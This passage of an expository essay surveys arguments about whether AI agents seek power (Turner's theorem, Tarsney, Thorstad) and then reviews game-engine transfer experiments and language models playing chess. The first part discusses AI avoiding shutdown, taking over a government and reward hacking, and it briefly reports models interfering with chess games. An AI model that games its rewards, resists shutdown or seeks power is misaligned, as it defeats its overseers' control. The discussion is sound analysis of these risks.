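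If room A stands for being switched off, and there are 99 rooms on the right instead of two, staying on is optimal with probability 99%. This is because the room with the highest reward is much more likely to be one of the 99, not because the machine has an instinct for survival. Turner and colleagues give the example of the video game Pac-Man, where dying leads to a single "game over" state and staying alive leads to thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even those that are nothing like the game's real score.

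The theorem does not depend on a particular distribution, because it is based on counting rearrangements. Suppose the rooms have rewards of 3, 2 and 1. There are six ways to assign these to A, B and C, and A gets the 3 in only two of them, so the other four favour going right. In general, suppose the final outcomes on one side include a copy of those on the other, once we relabel the states. Then for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the larger side as the smaller.

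A move that leads to more power is not always more likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues constructed an environment where one move leads to more power than another (3/4 against 2/3) but is optimal only a third of the time. This can happen because power is an average over goals, and a move can raise that average by helping a great deal with a few of them.

The proof assumes that the world is finite, that the agent can observe it completely and behaves optimally, and that the two sides have the right kind of symmetry. The version about final outcomes also assumes that the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. Turner and colleagues point out that trained systems are rarely optimal and that real tasks usually hide part of the world from the agent. They say that they have not proved that superintelligent machines will seek power. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal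 agents would also gather resources at other agents' expense.

### When power is worth seeking

The philosopher Christian Tarsney wanted a result that depended less on the details of one model. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) considers an agent facing a tree of choices and chance events that lead to various outcomes. At any point in the tree, the agent can bring about some range of "lotteries", meaning probability distributions over the outcomes, and the wider that range is, the more power the agent has.

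Tarsney imagines a random agent to represent our ignorance about a future machine's goals. The agent maximises expected utility, which is the value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Its preferences are drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance and no pattern of preferences ruled out except complete indifference. He distinguishes three grades of instrumental convergence. A goal is *weakly* convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the option that ranks higher on it as the one that ranks lower, *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked option, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses that option with probability 1.

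The grade depends on what we mean by saying that situation X gives more power than situation Y:

| X gives more power than Y if | Grade of convergence |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and some others | Strict |
| Y's lotteries all lie in the interior of X's range, so that X extends it in every direction | Absolute |
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and some others, after we swap the labels of some outcomes | Weak |
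| Y's lotteries all lie in the interior of X's range after we swap the labels of some outcomes | Strict |

Survival roughly fits the first row. An agent that stays on can always do nothing, which gets it the same result as being switched off, or it can do something else. Money and computing power are closer to the second row because they help with almost anything.

Real choices are rarely so simple, because gaining one ability usually means giving up another. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what a random agent will choose. His proof works for three or more outcomes, and this example uses four. Position 1 lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Position 2 lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one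 will prefer position 1, because it is then certain to be satisfied, while position 2 gives it a chance of only 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome will prefer position 2, which gives it a chance of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Much of ordinary politics involves choices like this, such as between a veto and the right to set the agenda, and we can't predict which a machine would want without knowing something about its goals.

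This difficulty disappears when the power is absolute. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and no agent can do better than that, whatever it wants. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of getting such power. It may predict little about future machines if they face many strong rivals and seizing power is risky and rules out other good things. Bostrom had similarly allowed that gathering resources might not be worthwhile for an agent competing with others of similar strength.

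Political domination is close to Tarsney's extreme within a single society, since others can't effectively contest it. His analysis therefore gives us little reason to expect a machine to scheme for a minor political office, but more reason to worry about one that could take over the whole government at little risk. We can't learn from decision theory whether any machine will be in that position, because that depends on what the machine can do and how well people can resist.

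Tarsney also leaves open whether gaining power means taking it from others. In one of his examples, friends ordering a pizza are so deferential that they would all accept any toppings one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes a contest when agents want different things and refuse to give way. He also does not argue that real machines will have anything like random goals.

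### From useful to catastrophic

David Thorstad, another philosopher, makes that gap between random and real goals central to his criticism. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people tend to run together:

- *Goal Realization*: certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
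- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose its power.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The third claim requires machines that care so little about people that they would find it acceptable to take power from all of humanity to achieve their goals.

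The usual informal argument is that training will produce such machines by accident. Developers reward something that only approximates what they want, or the machine learns a goal that differs from theirs in new situations. Thorstad accepts that both things happen. One program that lost points for every dry tomato plant it could see put a bucket over its head. Another, which had learned to open chests with keys, began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. But these were very simple systems, and a machine can have the wrong goals without threatening anybody, for example if it slightly overvalues green tea. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a language model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

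Pinker had similarly argued that a machine clever enough to rewire our brains would surely understand what we meant by an instruction. This is hard to reconcile with his own separation of intelligence from motivation, which implies that a machine could understand what we meant and still not care. Thorstad's version is better because developers train language models to act on what people mean as well as to understand it. But his example is only a conversation, and turning down an appalling plan when someone asks about it is much easier than staying within limits throughout a long task that rewards success.

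Thorstad's objections to the theorem are more damaging. Suppose the left path at the fork now leads to a hundred rooms where the machine can only count sheep, and it can never leave this group of rooms. With B and C still on the right, going left is optimal for a patient machine with probability 100/102, or about 98%. Thorstad calls such a place Dreamland. If we could use the theorem to predict how real machines would behave, engineers could make them safe by adding a Dreamland. We might object that any sensible machine would see that the hundred rooms are much the same, but then we can't predict much about what it will do from the number of states on each side, and the argument that it will avoid being switched off relied on that number.

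Thorstad also objects that a machine acts on the rewards it has, not on rearrangements of them. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on those two outcomes would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he nearly became one. Training, like upbringing, doesn't assign values at random. And even if a machine did avoid being switched off, it might do so for a good purpose, such as saving the whales.

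Dreamland shows that counting states is a poor way to predict behaviour, but it does not undermine the arguments of Omohundro and Russell, which begin with a particular goal. A robot that wants to fetch coffee has no use for the sheep rooms, however many there are. Those arguments need a premise about which goals training produces and how much weight those goals give to people, and we can only find that out by studying trained systems.

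Thorstad claims only that the leading arguments fail to establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which could still be true. The catastrophe in question is also much larger than political domination, since a machine that ruled one country for twenty years would not have permanently disempowered humanity. A fairly strong form of Goal Pursuit would be enough for that kind of rule, and Thorstad's objections count less heavily against it.

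### Does a chess engine have goals?

The theorem can apply to a chess engine, but only within the game. The engine's states are positions and its actions are legal moves, so "power" means having good options in the game, not control over its power supply, its programmers or money. The engine protects its king and pieces for roughly the reason Omohundro gives, since a checkmated side can't win.

*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), an essay from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, objects to Omohundro that more computing power could never lead a chess program to pursue its goal outside the space of moves it searches. Jebari and Lundborg made a similar argument about AlphaZero. The objection is correct for an engine like Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, but Omohundro's robot can act in the world and predict what will happen if someone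 unplugs it. The essay goes on to raise algorithms with a wider search space, for which the objection is no longer true simply by definition.

An online debate titled *Chess bots do not have goals* further explored what a wider space would change. The opening post argued that we shouldn't even describe a chess program as trying to win. The program doesn't object when its opponent makes an illegal move, bait weaker players into mistakes or look for more games to win. Describing it as "trying to win" predicts its moves very well, but many different goals would produce the same moves on the board and different behaviour off it. In an example from Omohundro's talk, a robot whose goal was to maximise a number in its memory that records its wins could change the number and never play again.

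A staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers superhuman AI extremely dangerous, replied that chess programs do pursue a goal but are safe because they can do so little. On this view, someone could check in advance that none of a chess program's possible outputs would hurt anyone, but could not do this for a general system.

The two sides agree about what Stockfish does and disagree mainly about the word "goal". If a goal is whatever a system's choices reliably bring about, Stockfish has one. This weak sense is enough for the claim that an agent will keep useful options open, which already holds in chess. Resisting shutdown or acquiring money requires much more. The system needs actions that affect its power supply or bank balance, and it must be able to work out that these matter to its goal. Seeking political power would require actions that influence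 people and some grasp of how institutions work. An agent could have all of this and still fall well short of full general intelligence, so step 3 sets a stronger requirement than the theory does.

The post's author doubted that a wide range of actions would be enough. A language model trained to play chess very well might still not acquire a desire to win that showed up elsewhere, because its training would not have rewarded one. The MIRI staff member agreed that current general systems may not pursue their goals very robustly. But a model doesn't need a lasting desire to win if a user tells it to win. A model that controls the computer it plays through can take actions that Stockfish can't, and in some experiments such models interfered with the game.

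## Experiments on what game engines carry from one game to another

A finished chess engine can only play chess, but some of its skill, or some of the method behind it, might be useful in another game. Researchers have measured how well each transfers. The results depend on how engines work internally, so this section starts with the engine that cannot play draughts.

### Search and evaluation in Deep Blue

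Since the earliest days of computer chess, programs have combined two functions, as Plaat explains in the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). A search function looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and an evaluation function gives each resulting position a numerical score. Alan Turing described this design in a 1952 paper, and Deep Blue used it.

The search assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the engine. Suppose Deep Blue has two possible moves. After the first, the opponent has two replies, which the evaluation function scores at +3 and −5 for Deep Blue. After the second, the replies score +1 and 0. The first move is worth −5 and the second is worth 0, so Deep Blue plays the second. A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning lets the engine skip much of the search. If Deep Blue already knows that the second move is worth 0, it can reject the first as soon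 as it finds the reply worth −5, without checking the other replies.

Most of the chess knowledge is in the evaluation. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes Stockfish's design and notes that Deep Blue's was very similar. Programmers list features of a position, such as each side's pieces, the pawn structure and the safety of the king. They give each feature a weight, and the program adds up the results. Further chess knowledge determines which moves the search tries first and which lines it cuts short. The program takes its first moves from a book of openings and its last ones from a table of solved endgames.

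Almost all of this would be useless for playing draughts. The program can only generate chess moves, so it can't capture a piece by jumping over it. Its evaluation function scores positions using features of chess, such as the king's safety and the number of pawns. Only the principle of the search still applies, because draughts players also take turns and want opposite results. Plaat notes that search methods of this kind were behind the breakthroughs in both games. But programmers who wanted to reuse Deep Blue's search would have to write new rules and a new evaluation function, which amounts to writing a draughts program.

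### AlphaZero's network, search and self-play

AlphaZero uses a neural network in place of the handwritten chess knowledge. The network takes in a position s and outputs p, which gives a probability for every possible move, and v, a number between −1 and 1 that estimates the result of the game. Silver and colleagues write this as (p, v) = f(s), where f depends on the network's weights, θ.

The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, uses both outputs. During training it runs 800 simulations before each move, each following one line of play from the current position. At every step, a simulation favours moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to good positions so far, and that earlier simulations have seldom tried. When the line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search updates the average evaluation of each move that led there. The moves tried most often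 across the simulations are the best candidates. Because the network steers the search towards promising lines, AlphaZero needed to examine only about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish.

AlphaZero's self-play starts from random weights, so its first games are close to nonsense. Each game ends with a result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity:

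(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

- The first term is large when the network predicted the wrong result.
- In the second term, π is the share of visits that each move received in the search. The term is large when the network gave low probabilities to moves that the search came to prefer.
- The third term discourages very large weights, and c sets how strongly.

Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search spends 400 of its 800 simulations on it. Training then pushes the network's probability towards 50%. The next search starts from better guesses, so it finds better moves, and these become the next targets. The only parts of this loop specific to chess are the rules and the way the program represents positions and moves.

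### A draughts position in a chess network

That representation alone prevents AlphaZero's chess network from playing draughts. The network's input consists of 119 grids of 8×8 numbers. For each of the last eight positions, six grids show where one player's pawns, knights, bishops, rooks, queens and king stand, six show the opponent's, and two record repetitions, for a total of 112 grids. The other seven give the colour to move, the move count, the castling rights and the number of moves without progress.

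The output consists of 73 grids of 8×8, or 4,672 numbers. Each number is the probability of picking up the piece on a particular square and moving it in a particular way. Fifty-six of the grids cover moves of one to seven squares in eight directions, eight cover knight's moves, and nine cover pawn promotions to a piece other than a queen.

Although English draughts also uses an 8×8 board, this network has no grid for a draughts man. To feed it a draughts position, we could put the men on the pawn grids, but the network learned its weights for those grids from millions of games in which pawns moved straight ahead and never jumped over anything.

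The output is a bigger problem. A single jump matches a chess output because it covers two squares diagonally. But a man on c3 might reach c7 by jumping through e5, capturing the men on d4 and d6, or through a5, capturing the men on b4 and b6. The nearest chess output, "from c3, four squares forward", cannot distinguish these moves. A triple jump from b2 through d4 and f6 to d8 has no output at all, since no chess piece moves two squares across and six forward. Even if a jump has a matching output, AlphaZero would remove it, because it uses the rules of chess to remove illegal moves and those rules exclude every jump.

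The chess network can't make any draughts moves until a person decides how to translate draughts into its inputs and its outputs back into draughts. Another translation would give different play, so it is misleading to say that the network plays draughts badly. The failure comes from the format, so it isn't evidence of whether anything the network learned about chess would help if someone fixed the format.

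### One method, three networks

Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each of three games. They used the same algorithm, network design and settings, except that they scaled the random noise that encourages exploration to the usual number of legal moves in each game. Each trained network then played 100 games against a leading program, with one minute per move.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
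|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 8×8×119 | 9×9×362 | 19×19×17 |
| Possible moves in the output | 4,672 | 11,259 | 362 |
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Games of self-play | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Opponent | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero |
| Wins, draws, losses | 28, 72, 0 | 90, 2, 8 | 60, 0, 40 |

The short training times are a little misleading, because 5,000 specialised chips were generating games at once. A person who played ten games of chess a day would need about 12,000 years to play 44 million. Even so, AlphaZero differed greatly from Deep Blue. To move it from chess to shogi, the team had to supply the rules and an encoding of the board and moves, and AlphaZero learned the rest in half a day. In the full paper, which *Science* published in 2018, AlphaZero again outperformed the strongest programs in all three games.

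Pedro Domingos doubted that AlphaZero's ideas would generalise. One reason to share his doubt was that the program needs exact rules to search with, and most situations in life have none. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) removed that requirement in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* with MuZero, a program that learns its own model of the game. The model has three parts. One turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, another predicts how those numbers will change after a given move and what reward will follow, and the last estimates the best moves and the likely result. MuZero searches ahead using these predictions instead of the rules. Training doesn't require the numbers to correspond to anything on the board, as long as the predictions are accurate.

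MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also learned 57 Atari video games, which have no turn-taking opponent and award points during play. Its median score was about 20 times that of human testers, and it beat the previous best program in 42 of the 57 games.

Domingos was therefore too pessimistic about how far the method would go, but it still had limits. Schrittwieser and colleagues did not address games with hidden information, such as poker. MuZero also needs a score and an enormous amount of practice. It trained on 20 billion frames of each Atari game, which is about ten years of continuous play. The team trained it from scratch for each game, so nothing it learned in one carried over to another.

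### Moving what an engine has learned

Testing whether chess knowledge is useful elsewhere requires solving the format problem first. O'Connor, Hoag and colleagues (2026) did this by hand for an engine of the older type in *Evolutionary Transfer Learning for Dragonchess*. Dragonchess is a chess variant played on three stacked boards of 12×8 squares. The team wrote a new program for its rules and scored positions with Stockfish's evaluation function, matching each piece to its closest chess equivalent. The dragon, for example, got the queen's value of 900 points.

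In a 50-round tournament, the version with unchanged chess scoring reached a rating of 1489. Four programs that moved at random rated between 1337 and 1450, so the chess knowledge helped very little. An automatic search then adjusted 25 of the numbers in the evaluation, and the rating rose to 1666, above two programs with piece values that people had chosen for Dragonchess. Even this version was not a strong player, since it won only 32 of its 50 games and half the entrants moved at random.

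*Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (Soemers, Mella and colleagues, 2021) describes a much larger test with networks like AlphaZero's. The team used Ludii, a system that can run more than 500 board games and represents them all in a consistent way. This let them connect a grid showing one player's pieces in one game to the same weights as the matching grid in another. Where games have several kinds of piece, they matched the pieces by name or by how similar their rules were. They also chose a network design that accepts a board of any size.

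They trained each network on one game for 20 hours and then moved it to another, where it played 300 games against a network that had spent 20 hours on that second game. A score of 50% would mean that the two were equally good. The team then gave the transferred network 20 more hours of training on the new game and repeated the match. These are some of the results:

| Trained on | Moved to | Score at once | Score after more training |
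|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, 9×9 board | Hex, 13×13 board | 100% | 100% |
| Minishogi | Shogi | 97% | 87% |
| Shogi | Minishogi | 0% | 36% |
| Gomoku | Connect6 | 37% | 95% |
| Hex, 11×11 board | Misère Hex, 11×11 board | 0% | 98% |
| Diagonal Hex, 13×13 board | Hex, 13×13 board | 0% | 0% |

Before further training, engines moved to a different game mostly scored close to 0%. The exceptions involved closely related games. Minishogi is shogi on a small board, and Gomoku and Connect6 are both about making a line of stones.

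In Hex, players try to connect opposite sides of the board, and in misère Hex whoever does so loses. A network that had learned to connect its sides in Hex at first lost every game of misère Hex. After more training, however, it beat the network trained only on misère Hex, presumably because a player who has to avoid connections also needs to recognise them.

In Diagonal Hex, only diagonal connections count. After training on this game and then for 20 extra hours on ordinary Hex, the network still lost every game to one that had started from scratch. Researchers call this kind of harm from earlier training negative transfer. Soemers and colleagues suggest that the connection rules may be too different, or that the network may have learned to expect draws, which are common in some versions of Diagonal Hex but impossible in Hex.

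The successes probably overstate how well transfer worked. After the extra training, a transferred network had trained for 40 hours in total, while its opponent had trained for 20. Training is also slower on large boards, so some of the opponents had learned little in their 20 hours. A network trained only on Hasami shogi, a simple game with one kind of piece, scored 53% at full shogi against the network trained on full shogi, probably because the shogi network was still very weak. If so, the 97% for minishogi is not very impressive either.

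Neither team tested transfer between chess and draughts. Networks transferred poorly even between games that are much more alike, so there is little reason to expect chess training to help much with draughts.

Even the settings of a training method may not carry over. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports that its developers considered tuning their system on small-board Go, which takes less compute, but decided that the best settings for Go were unlikely to suit chess. Search rules seem to carry over better. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes search rules that researchers developed automatically on one set of games. When the researchers attached these rules to networks that others had trained separately across 17 games, the rules did as well as a tuned version of AlphaZero's search rule, without retraining the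 networks.

### One network for several games

All these networks began with a single game. Researchers could instead train one network on several games from the start, but AlphaZero's design prevents this. Its last layers need an input of fixed size, so it can't process even a slightly larger board. *AlphaViT* (Fujita, 2024) replaces the main part of the network with a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It cuts the board into overlapping patches and can process any number of them. An extra input specifies which game is being played.

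Fujita trained one such network on Connect 4, Gomoku and Othello together and compared it with separate AlphaZero networks for each game. The comparison used Elo ratings, in which a 200-point lead means the stronger player should score about 76%. The shared network finished 164 points behind AlphaZero at Connect 4, 14 behind at Gomoku and 86 behind at Othello. A version with twice as many layers came within about 75 points of AlphaZero in all three. The shared networks therefore lost little strength by learning three games at once, although they were larger than the AlphaZero networks, and Fujita's AlphaZero was a small reimplementation trained on home computers.

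Fujita also tested the shared network on smaller boards with the same rules, where it did much worse. On a 6×6 Othello board it rated 1090, only about 200 points above a player that moved at random and far below a simple handwritten program. A similar network trained only on full-size Othello rated 1819 on the small board. So training on three games did not produce a better general grasp of board games, at least at this scale, and here it seems to have made the network less adaptable.

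### Why learning a new game can erase an old one

Fujita's network practised its three games in rotation. When a network learns one game and then another, the second round of training often destroys what it learned in the first. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because both games use the same weights. During training on the second game, the algorithm changes any weight that will improve play in that game, and the new data doesn't show the damage to the old skill.

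In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), researchers trained a single network on ten Atari games in random order, sometimes returning to earlier games. Under ordinary training, the network never learned to play more than one game. Its total score across all ten stayed below 1, on a scale where 1 is human level at a single game. The researchers then estimated which weights were important for earlier games and penalised changes to them, a technique they called elastic weight consolidation. With this technique, the network learned to play several games.

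Forgetting remains a problem. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents learned four parking tasks one after another. Practice at perpendicular parking slightly improved their diagonal parking before they had practiced it. But two of the three learning algorithms showed signs of forgetting earlier tasks after a switch, and the third retained them only while its memory still contained enough recorded examples. In an earlier study, *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), elastic weight consolidation reduced forgetting but did not stop it.

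Replaying old experience seems to help more. Alyahya, Al Siyabi and colleagues (2026), in *ARROW*, trained an agent on six Atari games in turn. They filled half of its memory with recent experience and the other half with a random sample of all its experience so far. The agent forgot substantially less than a standard agent with the same amount of memory. Forgetting also occurs outside small game-playing networks. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) found it in models that handle both images and text, when developers trained them further by reinforcement learning.

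Forgetting prevents an engine from becoming more general by learning chess, then draughts, then bridge, as a person might. It is much less of an obstacle if developers can mix all the tasks together from the start, as Fujita did with three games and as developers of language models do with text on thousands of subjects.

### From game engines to AI as a whole

The experiments on trained engines support Jebari and Lundborg's theoretical argument that getting better at one game doesn't enable a system to play others. What an engine has learned is useful in close variants of its game, but elsewhere it is often useless and occasionally harmful.

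The methods apply much more widely than the engines, since MuZero's method learned 60 games. But every one of those games has a score and a fixed set of moves, and a program can play it millions of times quickly and at little expense. Politics has no such score or fixed set of moves, and a program cannot practise on millions of real elections. Self-play of this kind is therefore an unlikely route to political skill unless someone can build a realistic simulation to practise in.

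The result can't be extended to AI as a whole, because the networks in these experiments were small and trained on only one to ten games. The experiments therefore hardly varied the breadth of training, which is what matters most for step 2. Fujita's comparison comes closest to testing it, but three board games are still a very narrow range. A network trained only on Diagonal Hex has nothing else to draw on when it plays Hex, whereas a model trained on a large part of the internet has the rules of both games in its training data, along with a great deal of advice on how to play them. Researchers have begun to test whether such training helps with unfamiliar games, using general-purpose models such as *Game-TARS* (2025).

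## Experiments on general-purpose models playing chess, draughts and unfamiliar games

AlphaZero's chess network cannot take in a draughts position because its input format has no way to represent draughts pieces. A language model can, because the rules, board and moves of almost any board game can be written as text. Researchers can therefore give a model the rules of a game it was not built to play and test how it plays. This directly tests step 1, the claim that today's AI systems each master one domain. The results depend heavily on whether the model has to follow the rules or to win.

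### Playing from written rules

Programs that could play both chess and draughts existed long before language models could attempt it. In general game playing, a framework proposed by the Stanford Logic Group, a program receives the rules just before the game starts and then plays without help from its programmers. Such programs were already competing in 2005. Their programmers don't know in advance which game will be played, so they can't supply an evaluation function written for chess. Typically, the program uses the rules to simulate many continuations and picks the move that led to the best results. But these programs could only play games, and somebody first had to write out the rules of each game in a special notation.

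That notation, the Game Description Language, consists of facts and rules. A fact might be that a square is empty, and a rule derives new facts from existing ones. In noughts and crosses, one rule is that a symbol holds a column if it is in all three of the column's cells. Other rules define the legal moves and the position that follows each move. Anything the rules don't make true counts as false, even if it was true one move earlier.

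Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, gave four general-purpose models descriptions of 35 games, with no extra training. The games included chess, draughts, Othello, a Rubik's cube and versions of Pac-Man and Snake. The researchers asked for the next position after a given move, all the legal moves in a position, and the position after a series of moves from the start. In the hardest task, the model had to make up a legal series of moves and give the resulting position. An ordinary program can interpret the descriptions without error, so the researchers could check every answer exactly. They counted an answer as fully correct only if it contained every required fact and no others.

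Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, did best. These are its shares of fully correct answers:

| Task | Draughts | Chess | Average of 35 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next position after one move | 100% | 85% | 96% |
| All legal moves | 80% | 15% | 84% |
| Position after five moves from the start | 65% | 65% | 73% |
| Position after seven moves from the start | 95% | 25% | 70% |
| Five legal moves of its own, and the result | 85% | 10% | 65% |

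The low score for listing chess moves understates how many moves the model found, because a single omission makes the whole list count as wrong. The researchers also measured partial success by dividing the number of items found in both the model's answer and the correct one by the number found in either. If a position has 30 legal moves and the model lists 27 of them plus three illegal ones, it scores 27 ÷ 33, or 0.82. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.78 in chess, so it usually found most of the moves.

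The results for single games are rough. One model scored higher at following draughts over seven moves than over five, which probably does not reflect a real difference in ability. The scores move in steps of 5 percentage points, which suggests about 20 tests per game, and any answer that the checking program could not read counted as wrong. The averages over all the games are steadier, falling from 86% after one move from the start to 70% after ten.

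In two versions of draughts on smaller boards, Gemini 2.5 Pro always worked out the next position correctly when given one from the middle of a game. Over seven moves from the start, it was right 15% of the time in one version and never in the other. The cause is probably a quirk in the game descriptions. They include the white squares, which draughts doesn't use, in the starting position, but no rule carries those squares forward. Under the rules as written, the squares therefore disappear after the first move, but the models often kept them. The description of another game, Farmers, lacks a rule that common sense would suggest. The models applied the rule anyway, although Gemini 2.5 Pro could point out the omission when asked.

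A person might well make the same mistakes, which come from expecting a game to work the way games usually do. A chess engine has almost the opposite problem with draughts. The mistakes would still matter to anyone who relied on a model to apply rules literally.

The models could also have been remembering the games from their training data. To test this, Świechowski and colleagues disguised the names in the descriptions. The word "cell" became "term12" in one version, "openvessel" in a second and a random string of characters in a third. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average over five moves fell from 73% with the normal names to 58% with numbered terms, 52% with unrelated words and 64% with random strings. Unrelated words may have lowered it most because their everyday meanings interfered. The researchers called the overall decline mild and concluded that the models can reason from the structure of the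 rules.

That reading fits Gemini 2.5 Pro's results but not those of all four models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B fell from 39% to between 1% and 8%, so it must have relied heavily on familiar names. A disguised game may also still be recognisable, because chess with new names has an 8×8 board and six kinds of piece, and these descriptions came from public collections.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small interactive games, is a better test of unfamiliar games because it provides no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model of that name had scored 99.9%. The score doesn't prove that the model could learn any game, because developers can prepare for a well-known benchmark, but a system built for a single game, as Deep Blue was for chess, could not have scored at all.

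### How Elo ratings work

A player can follow the rules perfectly and still lose every game. Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo designed so that the difference between two ratings predicts the result. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. If a player has rating R and the opponent has rating Q, the player's expected score per game is:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((Q − R) ÷ 400))

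Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5, and a player who is 400 points ahead has an expected score of 0.91. These predictions depend only on the difference between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would not change them. A rating is therefore meaningful only relative to the group of players it was based on. To place a language model on a scale that people use, researchers must have it play opponents already rated on that scale.

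*LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested general-purpose models at chess in two stages. First, more than 50 models each played 30 games against an opponent that picked legal moves at random. On its turn, a model could view the board, get a list of legal moves, or make a move. Even with this help, only reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, scored above 50%. Of the 44 models that scored at all, the 29 without such training won fewer than 1% of their games on average. They lost 72% of their games by failing to give a valid response and drew most of the others. The random opponent rarely checkmated them.

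The strongest models then played Dragon, a chess engine with adjustable skill, at levels equivalent to ratings of 250 to 1375 on the website chess.com. For each model, the researchers found the rating at which the formula predicts the model's actual total score. For example, a model that takes 7.5 points from 30 games against an engine rated 750 has scored 25%. The formula predicts that score for a player rated about 190 points below its opponent, so the model's rating is about 560.

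The highest rating was about 758, for OpenAI's o3 at low reasoning effort. This is slightly above the average player on chess.com. By the rating formula, a player rated 758 should score about 95% against Dragon at its weakest level and about 3% against the version rated 1375.

Some of the weakness came from the test's format, so a rating from such a test partly measures how well a model handles that format. OpenAI's o4-mini, also at low effort, scored 73% against the random player. When the researchers put the board and the legal moves directly into its instructions, so that it only had to choose a move, it scored 97%. Removing the list of legal moves lowered another model's score from 62% to 37% but raised o4-mini's from 73% to 87%.

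### How strong are the models?

Models from about that time did similarly poorly in other tests. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) ran more than 800 games with 13 models. None beat Maia-1100, a program that plays like a human amateur, and some couldn't even beat a player that moved at random.

In August 2025, Google's data science platform Kaggle held a chess exhibition for eight leading models, which o3 won. The models played from text alone, without tools. The Spectator's chess column called the play "woeful", but noted that most games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves. Almost all the games began with the Sicilian defence, presumably because people write about it so much.

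The exhibition launched a permanent ranking called Game Arena. Google planned more than a hundred matches between every pair of models, according to *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, but the organisers later put the figure at more than 40, in a statement quoted by Chessdom. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the ranking, according to Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*. The ranking compares models only with each other, so it doesn't measure how well they would play against people.

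Ratings rose quickly in the following months. The Aggregate Digest reported in April 2026 that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had reached 1511 on the leaderboard that accompanies *LLM Chess*, up from the previous best of 1087, set by OpenAI's GPT-5 at medium effort. In the same month, Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, listed the same Gemini model at 1869 on a different leaderboard. In July it scored only 1149 on a third test, ChessBench, as the blogger jonathan reported in *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (2026).

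| Test | Date | Best model | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Chess, original study | December 2025 | o3, low effort | 758 |
| LLM Chess, leaderboard | April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1511 |
| AI Chess Leaderboard, reasoning models | April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1869 |
| ChessBench | July 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1149 |

The last three rows are for one model, yet on a single scale a player rated 1869 should score about 98% against a player rated 1149. The tests use different opponents and give the models different amounts of help, and the *LLM Chess Leaderboard* warns that ratings from different groups of players are not comparable. The first two rows are the best evidence of progress because both are anchored to the same engine. The comparison isn't perfect, since the leaderboard also counts games against the random player, but a gain of about 750 points is far too large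 for that to explain.

On any of these scales, the models were much weaker than a grandmaster, let alone an engine like Stockfish. These ratings all predate GPT-6 Astra, so they probably understate how well the leading models of December 2026 can play. Claims that language models are hopeless at chess are out of date if they rely on tests from 2025.

### Why broad models play weak chess

ChessBench suggests that much of the difficulty general-purpose models had with chess in mid-2026 was in keeping track of the board. Even the best model forfeited up to 8.5% of its games by making an illegal move, and weaker models from the leading companies forfeited up to about a third. When Claude Opus was given a list of legal moves, its share of legal moves rose from 8% to 73%. These figures are somewhat uncertain because jonathan took them from a summary written by another Claude model.

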